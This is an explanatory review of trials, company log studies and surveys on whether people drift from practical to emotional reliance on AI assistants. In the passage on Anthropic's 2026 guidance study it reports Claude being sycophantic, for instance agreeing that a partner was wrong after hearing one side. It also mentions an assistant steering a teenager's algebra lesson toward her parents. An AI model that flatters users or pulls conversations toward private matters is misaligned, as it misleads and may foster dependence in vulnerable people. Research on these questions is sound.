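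The trial fixed the subject of each conversation before the model wrote anything, so it could not test the way memory seems most likely to contribute to drift, which is by changing the subject. The stored note did this when it led the assistant to ask the sixteen-year-old about her parents during an algebra lesson. Even if memory does little to deepen conversations that are already personal, it could still turn practical ones personal. Other trials of memory have used different products and lengths of use, and they need to be weighed alongside this one.

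### Where current assistants fall on the scale

The researchers also measured how friendly commercial models are, since the five versions of Llama were built for an experiment. They sent 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 scored about the same as the steered Llama would at a λ of 0.28, which is between the unchanged version and the one people in the trial found most appealing.

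This makes the trial more relevant to ordinary assistants than its artificial set-up suggests, but the match is approximate. Each model wrote only one reply to each prompt, and the prompts came from the set the team had written to test the steering vector, so many of them invited a personal answer. A model could score highly on these and still be businesslike when helping with a spreadsheet. Equal scores also don't mean equal effects on people, since a model released in 2025 writes better than Llama 3.1 and may be friendly in subtler ways.

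Before the trial began, the researchers asked all 2,028 participants about their past use of AI. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. The same figures appear in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where Kirk did part of her work on the trial. Of the participants who had used AI this way, 68% had turned to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT and only 5% to a companion product. Such use has since grown, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026).

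Heavy AI users were 11 times more likely to have sought company or support from AI than people who rarely or never used it. Heavy users could have drifted into seeking company from AI, or people who already wanted company could have become heavy users for that reason.

The trial offers some evidence on selection, because participants' own habits and circumstances mattered, in some cases more than the model's manner did. Regardless of version, heavy users reported more reliance and sadness at the end, and scored 19.9 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. People who began the trial lonelier and with fewer connections found the model less engaging than others did but wanted more AI companionship afterwards.

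But the researchers found no group on whom the combination of a friendly model and emotional topics had an especially strong effect. They ran 104 tests for such differences, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. People's need and the model's design seem to have had additive effects, with the friendly version affecting lonely and well-connected people by similar amounts. However, detecting a difference between groups takes far more people than detecting an average effect, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

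### Paid to keep talking

Participants were paid and could miss only one session a week, so the trial can't show whether people with a friendlier model would have opened it more often, stayed longer or turned to it late at night. The closest measure was a question about future intentions, and people are poor at predicting their own habits. Participants also used the model for only ten minutes each weekday, while some people talk to an assistant for hours. The cold versions might look less appealing over time if people were free to leave.

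All the participants were adults, so the results may not apply to younger users. They used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that was already well behind the best assistants when the trial ran from April to June 2025. A newer model might be better at using its memories at the right moment, which would matter most for the memory result. It might also be better at correcting people kindly, which would weaken the link between friendliness and flattery.

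The trial's main limitation as evidence about drift is that it assigned the topics. As in the 28-day trial with ChatGPT, participants could not move from practical matters to private ones unprompted. Neither list of topics included anything like homework. The student with the maths exam would have spent the month discussing her family or government policy. The trial would have measured what happened after the topic was chosen, but in her own life she made that choice after about two weeks of algebra.

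## Trials of memory, voice and type of conversation

Half of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked about politics, which may have hidden some of the effect of memory. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at the AI lab Google DeepMind tested memory only in personal conversations. They had 992 adults ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days.

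### Five days of relationship advice

The chatbot introduced a new topic each day, such as an old hurt, a person who left the participant drained, or a difficult conversation they needed to have. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions. The control version started afresh every day. The memory version received a running summary of all earlier sessions. Everyone had filled in a long questionnaire beforehand about their personality, work, values and recent life events, and the survey version received a profile that a model had written from the person's answers.

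Neither kind of personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot. After each session, they rated their closeness to it by choosing one of seven pictures, scored from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.16 for the control version, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. Closeness rose in all three groups by about 0.15 points a session, or 0.6 over the study. Based on the paper's standard error, the plausible effect of memory ranges from about −0.2 to +0.3 points, so repeated use increased closeness more than memory plausibly could have.

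People also found the chatbot more competent and useful as the days went by, again regardless of version. Personalisation made no significant difference to how friendly or creepy they found it, or to how much they regretted what they had shared.

After the last session, the researchers tested whether people relied too much on wrong information. They offered a bonus for listing up to 20 physically possible uses for a paperclip, and people could open a box of AI suggestions and copy from it. Ten of the 20 suggestions were supposed to be impossible, such as extending a wifi signal or slicing bread. On average, the memory group accepted 0.12 more of these than the control group, and the survey group accepted 0.17 more. Neither difference was significant. The memory group also accepted about 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions, but this analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number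 of tests.

The paperclip task is a narrow test of trust. Everyone saw the same prewritten suggestions, none of which drew on personal information, and one of the "impossible" uses, replacing a compass needle, works if the paperclip is magnetised. Copying a bad idea for using a paperclip is also very different from accepting a flattering account of a quarrel with a friend. Memory profiles made the latter kind of error more common in Jain and colleagues' tests of models.

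### Saying more without noticing

Memory did not change how much people thought they had disclosed. The memory and control groups gave similar ratings of how intimate or deep each day's conversation had been, and similar answers at the end of the trial about whether they had discussed things such as their deepest feelings or sources of guilt.

The transcripts differed more between the two groups. The researchers had a model count each separate feeling, opinion, personal experience or fact that people shared about themselves. The count rose by about 0.16 a session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. Over the whole study, the count averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and experiences.

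This analysis was exploratory too, but it is the trial's most relevant result for drift because it measures what people did. It would also fit the unnoticed drift in Vecchione and colleagues' interviews. However, a count does not measure intimacy, since several opinions about a colleague may reveal less than one admission about a marriage.

Some differences between the groups may not come from memory. After the first session, the memory group was 0.34 points less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, on a seven-point scale, even though the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The researchers suggest that people may resist advice from a model that seems to know them too soon. That could explain a similar drop of 0.39 points in the survey group, but not the one in the memory group.

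A more likely explanation, which the paper gives in a footnote, is that both personalised versions had extra instructions, for example that very few replies should be generic. The published instructions for these versions also tell the model to match the user's emotional intensity and avoid escalating it, but the published control instructions do not. The trial therefore compared versions that had both memory and extra instructions with a version that had neither.

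Akbulut and colleagues also asked people before and after the study how comfortable they would be taking a personal problem to various advisers. By the end, the control group was more comfortable asking the chatbot than a friend, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale after adjusting for earlier answers. The gap between the chatbot and an expert such as a therapist was similar. Memory made no significant difference to people's comfort with the chatbot.

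The researchers report that comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. They suggest that a chatbot working from a large file of personal data feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show that the conversations caused the fall.

Memory may have made people slightly more wary. All the groups became more accepting of seeking advice and emotional care from AI, but the memory group ended up less accepting of both than the control group.

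### Text, voice and set topics

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, varied how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, asked American adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The researchers randomly assigned a third of the participants to type, a third to speak to a voice instructed to be "formal, composed, and efficient", and a third to speak to one instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". Within each group, a third could talk about anything, a third received a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and a third received a daily non-personal prompt, such as how to explain to a child why leaves change colour.

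The assigned versions affected how long people used the assistant. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 typing, though the researchers had to estimate the typing time. People who could choose their subject averaged 6.0 minutes, compared with 5.1 for those given personal prompts and 4.9 for those given non-personal ones.

The evidence that the versions affected people's feelings is much less clear, because two analyses in the paper give different results. In the first, people who used either voice were slightly less emotionally dependent at the end than those who typed, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal prompts were 0.06 points less dependent than those who could choose any topic, but 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale. The second analysis, which used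 weekly answers and accounted for the similarity between answers from the same person, showed no significant effect of voice or topic on dependence, loneliness, socialising or problematic use.

The second analysis is safer to rely on because the first appears to count each participant five times. The first analysis's published statistics imply about 4,900 observations, but the study had only 981 participants. Counting them this way would make the margins of error too small by a factor of about 2.2 (√5).

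Both analyses include only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so the groups may no longer have been alike by the end. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use and adjusted for that measurement, which would hide any effect the versions had during that week.

In the transcripts, people who typed disclosed more about themselves than those who spoke, perhaps because nobody nearby can overhear typing. But ChatGPT's replies also differed, with a model classing 47% of its messages as empathetic in the typed conversations, 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral one. People shared more information and thoughts with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but a similar amount of feeling. They also made more small talk with the engaging voice, and used the neutral voice more for advice.

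### Heavy users given non-personal tasks

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, after adjusting for their earlier scores. Participants chose how long to use it beyond a daily minimum, so this is a correlation. Long conversations may make people lonelier, or people who are having a bad month may use it more.

Longer daily use, which participants chose themselves, went with a steeper rise in emotional dependence among people randomly assigned non-personal prompts than among those given a free choice of topic. The difference was 0.05 points on the five-point scale for each standard deviation of extra time. Taken at face value, this would mean that someone could become emotionally dependent on an assistant by using it for practical tasks, without telling it anything private.

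Random assignment made the topic groups alike at the start, but it does not make their heavy users comparable, because participants chose how long to keep talking. Someone who stays well past the required five minutes to discuss recycling may be more unusual than someone who does the same with a subject of their own choosing.

The statistics are also weak. The published p-value is 0.006, but it comes from the analysis that seems to count each person five times. Correcting for that would raise it to about 0.2, which is not significant.

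The conversations may also have been personal at times. One prompt asked for help deciding whether to confront a noisy neighbour, and another for practice at declining an invitation. Participants were allowed to change the subject after starting with the prompt, and long sessions gave them the most opportunity to do so. The paper does not report whether heavy users in this group moved on to private matters, although that would have been the trial's most direct evidence of drift.

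The non-personal conversations generally contained little emotion. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest that heavy users may have come to rely on ChatGPT for decisions and problem-solving instead of comfort. Their dependence scale would partly measure this reliance. Someone who uses an assistant for work could agree that they always need it to be available, but would be less likely to agree that they feel "an unbearable emptiness" when it distances itself.

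The result for problematic use, which includes opening the chatbot without meaning to and losing sleep over it, is sturdier. Among people who already scored high on this after the first week, those given non-personal prompts scored higher at the end than those given a free choice. By the paper's estimates, the difference would be about 0.2 points for someone who scored 2 out of 5 after a week, and almost zero for someone with the average score of 1.2. This result would still hold after the correction for counting people five times, although few people scored as high as 2.

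Shi and colleagues cite a 28-day trial, apparently this one, in which conversations about non-personal topics barely changed whom people preferred to confide in. Practical tasks may therefore strengthen a habit of opening the app without making people want to confide in it. A student with that habit would still have the assistant at hand when something went wrong at home.

### Getting used to a new companion

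When people who already have a companion chatbot try a new one, their feelings about it can worsen before they improve. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI about their own companions. They then invited some of these users to talk to a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. In the first week 110 people took part, and 84 remained in the fourth.

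The table shows how far the new chatbot fell short of people's own companions, in points on rating scales.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

At first, people seem to have judged the new chatbot partly by the standards of the old one. Those who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate the new one highly, which suggests that people carry over their habits of relating to a chatbot. The gap between the two widened on 16 of the 22 measures in the second week, then narrowed on most of them. Depth of disclosure to the new chatbot, however, started almost a point behind and caught up mainly in the last two weeks, roughly as a theory of gradual disclosure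 would predict.

Some of the recovery may be due to dropout. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that less engaged people were more likely to drop out, which would raise the later averages even if nobody's feelings changed. They also predict that ratings of the new chatbot would match those of people's own companions after two to four more conversations, but they extrapolate from a curve fitted to only four weeks of data.

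The study is also weaker evidence about general-purpose assistants than its description of the chatbot as "generic" suggests. The chatbot's hidden instructions began by describing it as an AI companion, and all the participants already used AI companions. The chatbot kept everyone's earlier chats, so the study cannot show what effect memory had.

### Adding data from the body

Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MEM-STRESS*, tested a stress-management chatbot whose memory included things people had never told it. They gave 30 adults a ring that recorded sleep, heart rate and activity. The chatbot could draw on these records and on summaries of past conversations. Another 30 adults used a version that had only the summaries. Both groups had 13 sessions over four weeks.

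When asked about their experience, 44.4% of the people with the ring praised the chatbot's personalisation, compared with 14.3% of those without it. Stress fell by 14.2% in the ring group and 3.6% in the other group, but the difference was not significant. The researchers did not assign people at random, and one of the two recruitment flyers advertised the ring, so people who liked the idea of being measured may have ended up in the ring group. The study suggests that body data can make a chatbot seem more personal, but it did not test whether people become attached to the chatbot.

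### Why the memory results differ

Only Kirk and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues randomly gave some people a chatbot with memory and others one without.

| | Kirk and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20, of 5 to 10 minutes, over four weeks | 5, of 15 to 20 minutes, over five days |
| Topics | Personal for one group, political for the other | Relationships for everyone |
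| How much people noticed memory | 51 points out of 100 on seeming to remember | 0.8 points on a seven-point scale of seeming personalised |
| Effect on the relationship | 3.0 points out of 100 closer to "friend" | No significant effect on closeness |

One trial found a small effect and the other found none, but the results are compatible. The effect of three points out of 100 in Kirk and colleagues' trial would be about 0.18 points on a scale from 1 to 7, which is within the DeepMind trial's plausible range of −0.2 to +0.3. If political conversations had halved the effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the effect in personal conversations would be about 0.36 points, slightly outside that range. The comparison is rough, because calling something a friend is different from feeling close to it. Still, it is evidence against memory having a large effect in personal conversations.

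Memory may have had less chance to affect people in the DeepMind trial. The trial lasted only five days, so the model had little to remember, and some of memory's effects in Kirk and colleagues' trial appeared only over time. The researchers also instructed the model to personalise subtly and not to mention its summary of past conversations. Such discreet memory should have little effect if people grow attached because they notice that a chatbot remembers them, but the far more noticeable memory in Kirk and colleagues' trial also had little effect.

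Another instruction, which matters more for drift, required the model to open each session by stating the day's topic neutrally, without referring to anything the person had said before. It could not, for example, greet someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet by asking how a difficult conversation with their sister had gone. The trial therefore removed one of the most obvious ways memory could start a personal conversation.

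Findings on disclosure depend on how researchers measure it. Shimgekar and colleagues cite earlier work in which long-term memory led people to disclose more to public-health chatbots, and the transcript counts in the DeepMind trial also suggest that memory increases disclosure. The questionnaires in that trial showed no difference. Kirk and colleagues asked people how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts, which could miss an increase in disclosure that people do not notice in themselves.

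## What conversation logs show

Researchers chose the topics in most of the trials. Conversation logs record what people bring up on their own, so they are the natural place to look for drift into confiding. The companies that run the assistants hold nearly all of these logs, and they mostly publish the share of conversations or messages on a given topic. These figures show how common personal talk is, but not how many people confide or what they first used the assistant for.

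### Two weeks of Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) draws on a sample of about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts over 13 days in April 2025. Claude sorted the conversations through a tool called Clio, so researchers saw only groups and totals. Anthropic excluded conversations that mainly produced content, such as blog posts or stories, and kept those driven by an emotional or psychological need, which it calls affective. These included advice about other people, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total.

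Most of these were about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%, which Anthropic attributes to training Claude to discourage it. The 2.9% is more relevant to confiding than the 0.5%, because someone who talks to Claude about their anxiety every week would fall under counselling rather than companionship. However, the 2.9% also includes people who asked once how to handle a difficult boss.

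Anthropic noticed that long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally "morph into companionship", even though the person had come for something else. This is the closest the company logs come to showing drift in progress, but Anthropic did not say how often it happens. These conversations were also personal from the start, so they show a later stage of drift than the step from algebra to exam nerves.

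The method would often miss that earlier step. Claude had to pick the categories that best described each conversation, so it would probably choose "other" for an hour of work on equations that included one remark about an argument at home. Anthropic did check its categories for gaps, using a separate sample of 116,015 conversations. Of those that Claude judged emotionally significant, 14% fell outside every affective category. Many involved medical information, dreams or poetry, which Anthropic had deliberately excluded.

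Sorting errors also matter more when the type of conversation being counted is rare. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), human raters labelled 100 conversations and agreed with Claude about the affective type 84.3% of the time. If Claude wrongly flagged just 1% of ordinary conversations as affective, about 10 of the 29 it counted in every 1,000 would be errors. It would also have missed some affective conversations, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower than 2.9%, but errors on this scale would not make a rare use common.

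People's language became slightly more positive between their first three messages and their last three. Claude resisted what they said or asked for in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. A pleasant conversation with little disagreement might well bring someone back, and Claude would need people to return in order to influence them. But Anthropic points out that people may also sound more positive at the end because they describe a problem first and discuss it more calmly afterwards. The study did not follow users, so it could not show whether they returned. It also covered only adults and text conversations.

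### Who holds the 580 conversations

Suppose 1,000 people each hold 20 conversations with an assistant in a month. Of those 20,000 conversations, 2.9% is 580, which could come from as few as 29 people or as many as 580.

| How the 580 are spread | People with any affective conversation | Affective conversations each |
|---|---|---|
| Thinly | 580 | 1 of 20 |
| In between | 116 | 5 of 20 |
| Concentrated | 29 | 20 of 20 |

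In the first case, more than half of all users have had one such conversation, but perhaps none of them treats the assistant as a confidant. In the last, 29 people use the assistant for nothing else, and they may have come for that from the start. Someone drifting from practical to personal use would look most like the people in the middle row, who do both. A steady share doesn't mean that nobody is changing, because if it is 2.9% again the next month, those could be the same 29 people or 29 others.

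Anthropic's appendix does contain one figure about users. In every affective category, the sample had at most 1.15 conversations per user, and Anthropic concludes that a few heavy users were not driving the results. This seems to favour the first row of the table, but it depends on how much of Claude's traffic the sample covered. If Anthropic had sampled one conversation in 100, each of the 29 people in the last row would have had a 2-in-11 chance of appearing at all, and would rarely have appeared twice. Those who did appear would have averaged:

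(20 × 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 1.10 conversations

A small enough sample would give a figure below 1.15 even if 29 people had every affective conversation. Anthropic warns that the result does not rule out heavy users.

### Why 6% is not twice 2.9%

A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported a higher figure. The company took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Claude classed 37,657 of these, or about 6%, as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives.

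The rise from 2.9% to 6% does not show that confiding doubled, because the two studies counted different things.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Talk driven by an emotional or psychological need | Asking what to do in one's own life |
| Would count only here | A lonely person who wants company | Someone asking which debt to pay first |
| What Anthropic counted | All sampled conversations | Conversations filtered for unique users |
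| Share | 2.9% | About 6% |

Health made up 27% of the guidance conversations, careers 26% and personal finance 11%. Relationships, the subject closest to confiding, made up 12%, or about 4,500 of the 639,000 conversations (0.7%). Some of the health and career questions must have been emotional too, but the published categories do not count those separately.

Sampling one conversation per user stops heavy users from dominating the results, but it doesn't show how many people have affective conversations. Suppose a study picks one conversation at random from each of 1,000 people. If 29 people always have affective conversations and the rest never do, 2.9% of the sample is affective. If 580 people have them once in every 20 conversations and the rest never do, the share is also 2.9% on average.

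In the 2026 study, some people told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. This fits a selection effect, in which people who lack other help are more likely to turn to AI. About 22% mentioned seeking support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The rest may have had other support without mentioning it, so this figure doesn't measure isolation.

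Other results are consistent with Claude influencing users. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships, for instance by agreeing that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. Users also pushed back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Across all domains, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Pushback therefore partly explains why Claude was more sycophantic about relationships, one of the subjects people would take to a confidant. Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom users would have asked otherwise.

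### What people send to ChatGPT

Personal talk also makes up a small share of the logs of ChatGPT, which has far more users than Claude. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards and had a model classify one message from each. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, games and role play for 0.4%, and requests for tutoring or teaching for about 10%.

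These numbers contradict an earlier analysis of posts on sites such as Reddit and Quora, which ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think the posts were unrepresentative. That is plausible, since few people would post about asking a chatbot to shorten an email. The logs are a much better guide to typical use than the posts.

ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even a 1.9% share is about 50 million a day. The share also depends on how the researchers classify messages. When they sorted them by purpose instead of topic, 11% expressed a view or feeling without seeking information or any action. That category is too broad to measure confiding, but it would include a message from someone who interrupts work on an essay to complain about their teacher.

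In the same study, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. This was mainly because existing groups of users changed what they used ChatGPT for, and less because new users arrived with different interests. The rise is therefore less likely to be just a result of later users being a different sort of people. But messages unrelated to work include recipes, shopping and homework, so people can send more of them without confiding in ChatGPT. The students who make up part of that 10% for tutoring would count as non-work users from their first question.

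Some of the most relevant conversations are missing because the researchers left out people who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and conversations that users had deleted. The 1.9% may be an underestimate, since people are probably more likely to delete a conversation about their marriage than one about a recipe. The sixteen-year-old with the maths exam would not appear in the OpenAI or Anthropic studies.

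Microsoft's published logs are less useful here. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-4o to match each of about 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant to the closest entry in a standard list of work activities. This is a sensible way to study jobs, but a complaint about a colleague would be classified as some kind of work, and the totals would not show that anyone had confided in Copilot.

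### Three months with the heaviest voice users

OpenAI has followed individual users at least once. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to accompany the 28-day trial with MIT. They used the classifiers to detect signs such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, or the assistant using a pet name. They focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on a given day joined the group and stayed in it.

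Even among the roughly 6,000 of these people who spoke mainly English to ChatGPT, emotional signs were unevenly distributed. For most of the classifiers, most people showed the relevant sign in almost none of their conversations, often fewer than 1%. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half. For these signs, at least, real use looks closer to the table's concentrated row than to its thin one.

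To see how people changed over three months, the researchers then took each person with at least 14 days of use and fitted a straight line to the daily share of their conversations showing each sign. Most lines were flat or fell slightly, while a small minority rose. If drift were the usual result of heavy use, many more lines should have risen.

This evidence is valuable because it follows the same people over time, but how they entered the group limits what it can show. They entered on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so their use was likely to fall afterwards whatever ChatGPT did, and some of the falling lines may reflect that. They were also heavy users before the tracking began, so someone who had already gone from homework to nightly conversations about their family would appear as a flat line at a high level. To study how drift starts, researchers would need to follow people from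 the day they opened their accounts.

Phang and colleagues could not tell from the logs why the signs became more common in some people. The model's behaviour might have drawn them in, or something might have happened in their lives. OpenAI wrote in its summary that it had not designed ChatGPT to replace or mimic human relationships, but that people might use it that way because of its conversational style. In effect, OpenAI acknowledged that the model could have this influence.

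Comparing the logs with the trial does help to separate the two explanations in the case of voice. In a preliminary set of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often when people spoke to ChatGPT as when they typed. But in the trial, where the researchers decided who would type and who would speak, ChatGPT's replies showed these signs more often in typed conversations. Much of the difference on the platform therefore probably comes from who chooses to speak and what they want to talk about, rather than from voice itself.

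In the same study, heavy users who had written custom instructions showed emotional signs about as often as those who had not. This does not rule out an effect of personalisation, because people write such instructions for many reasons, including to get shorter answers. But it is consistent with the trials, in which giving an assistant information about a person changed the relationship little.

### An estimate that counts people

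In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of emotional dependence, as The Decoder reported. That is about 1.2 million of some 800 million weekly users, though OpenAI described its numbers as rough.

The 0.15% is compatible with the higher shares from other studies because it counts signs of dependence. A person can confide in an assistant for months without depending on it, so these signs should be much rarer than personal conversations. They should also be rarer than turning to AI for company or emotional support at least once in a year, which a third of Kirk and colleagues' British participants said they had done.

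A weekly figure also leaves open how long people stay in the group. If the same 1.2 million people showed these signs every week, that would still be the total after a year. If a tenth of them stopped each week and new people took their place, the total over 52 weeks would be:

1.2 million + (51 × 0.12 million) ≈ 7.3 million

In the first case, a fairly small group would have a lasting problem, while in the second, many more people would go through a shorter period of dependence, perhaps during a crisis. These call for different responses, and OpenAI could find out which is closer to the truth by checking how many of one week's accounts reappear the next.

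### Histories that users handed over

The ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected avoid two of these problems, because they came from users rather than the company and cover each person's use over months or years. Personal subjects are more common in them than in OpenAI's data. Mental health accounts for 5.7% of the conversations and roleplay for 6.4%, compared with 1.9% and 0.4% for OpenAI's nearest categories. But the researchers recruited only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and drew up their own list of topics. Their percentages are also less precise than they look, since GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on the topic in 70% of the conversations they checked.

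Conversation topics changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the two models that people mainly used. Under GPT-4o, the share of conversations about maths was 36% lower and the share about programming 52% lower. The share about health was 33% higher, mental health 19% higher and roleplay 186% higher. This change is consistent with people drifting from tasks to personal matters, but also with people keeping their practical uses and adding others, since any new subject lowers the share of the old ones.

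Heavier use alone could produce much of the rise, from around 40% to nearly 70%, in the proportion of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month. If one conversation in 20 is companion-like, a person who holds 10 conversations a month has a 40% chance of having at least one:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 23 conversations, the chance is 69%, even if the person treats the assistant no differently. The average share of companion-like exchanges, which also grew, is a better measure because it does not rise automatically with use. It still overstates confiding, because the most common subject of these exchanges, at 43%, was roleplay, which need not involve telling ChatGPT anything private. Mental health came second, at 24%.

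People gave away personal information in 26% of exchanges in which ChatGPT used human-like language, compared with 20% of those in which it did not. The human-like language may have encouraged them, but a person who mentions a bereavement also prompts a more human-like reply. People took up a suggestion or follow-up question from ChatGPT in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o and almost 50% afterwards, and did so more often in companion-like conversations than in others. Many of these follow-ups must have been practical, such as an offer to turn a list into a table. Still, an assistant that ends its replies with a question has many more chances to move a conversation from, say, an exam to how someone feels about it.

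### What it would take to see drift

Outsiders can rarely check what the companies report. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (Guo, *MIT Technology Review*, August 2026) quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' data: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." For this reason, the AI Observatory, a public project that Reuel co-leads, gathers and analyses real conversations.

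Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside groups each used a renamed version of Clio to study their own questions in about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Early results from a University of Oxford team indicate that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. The team has not shown which came first, and a cheerful user may bring out a warmer reply.

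The pilot's privacy rules make drift hard to study. Each project draws a fresh random sample, and the tool does not yet support research that follows users over time, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The software also discards groups with too few people, and Anthropic plans to raise that minimum substantially. This is reasonable because an outsider should not be able to work out who asked Claude about leaving their husband, but the minimum is most likely to hide patterns that affect a small minority of users.

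Researchers could make some progress without following individual users. The tool has Claude answer the same questions about every conversation, so they could ask whether each one began with a task and then became personal. They could then measure how often the change that Anthropic noticed in 2025 occurs, and include conversations that started with homework or a spreadsheet.

Researchers could learn more from records that follow individual users over time. They could take people whose first 20 conversations were all practical and count how many were regularly bringing private problems to the assistant six months later. They could compare that group with people who confided in the assistant in their first week and presumably came for that purpose. They could also study features that companies release in stages. If memory reached paying users in one country before others, a rise in confiding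 among the first group alone would be good evidence that memory contributes to the drift towards confiding. If both groups changed together, the cause would more likely be something else.

Even complete logs would begin on the day a person opened an account. They could show that the student asked about algebra for two weeks before she mentioned her parents, but not whether the shouting had started years earlier or whether she also talked to a friend about it. Researchers would also have to ask her. Phang and colleagues linked survey answers to conversations for about 400 people, and those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations. But they surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether the feeling of friendship or the emotional conversations came first.

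## What surveys of young people and adults show

Surveys cover children under 18, whom the company studies left out. Researchers can use them to ask about friends, family and loneliness as well as the chatbot. But the results depend on people remembering their own habits and being willing to admit to them.

### Homework and feelings

The most detailed figures come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The group, which campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 86% used AI. Of those users, 85% had used it for help with schoolwork and 37% to discuss their feelings or personal problems. The group's summary of the findings, *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026), describes AI as "not just a homework helper anymore" and, for some children, a confidant.

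The published figures do not state how many children do both, but they set a minimum. Since 15% of users never use AI for schoolwork, at most 15 of the 37 percentage points who discuss feelings could come from that group:

37 − 15 = 22

At least 22% of users therefore use AI both for homework and to discuss their feelings, which is six in ten of those who have discussed their feelings. If the two uses were unrelated, the overlap would be about 31% of users. Either way, most children who confide in AI also use it for homework, but so do most children who use AI at all. The overlap alone is weak evidence that children drift from one use to the other.

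| Age | For fun | For schoolwork | To discuss feelings or problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 91% | 74% | 29% |
| 13 to 15 | 84% | 91% | 39% |
| 16 to 17 | 91% | 94% | 48% |

Using AI assistants for schoolwork and confiding in them both become more common with age, so a survey that mixed ages would show a correlation between them even if neither led to the other. The youngest users more often use assistants for fun than for schoolwork, so homework may not be the first use for many children.

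Most children who confide in AI do so only occasionally. Among children who use AI, 13% discuss their feelings with it at least once a week, compared with 48% who use it that often for schoolwork. Because people turn to confidants regularly, the weekly figure, equal to about 11% of all children surveyed, is a better measure of how many use AI as a confidant. Asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. For schoolwork, 23% would ask a chatbot first.

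A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI agreed that it sometimes understands them better than most people do, compared with 3% of the other users. This is weak evidence that the feeling mostly comes with confiding or after it. If good help with algebra usually made children feel understood, and they confided only later, a fair number of those who had not yet confided should feel understood. The low figure could also mean that children confide soon after they start to feel understood.

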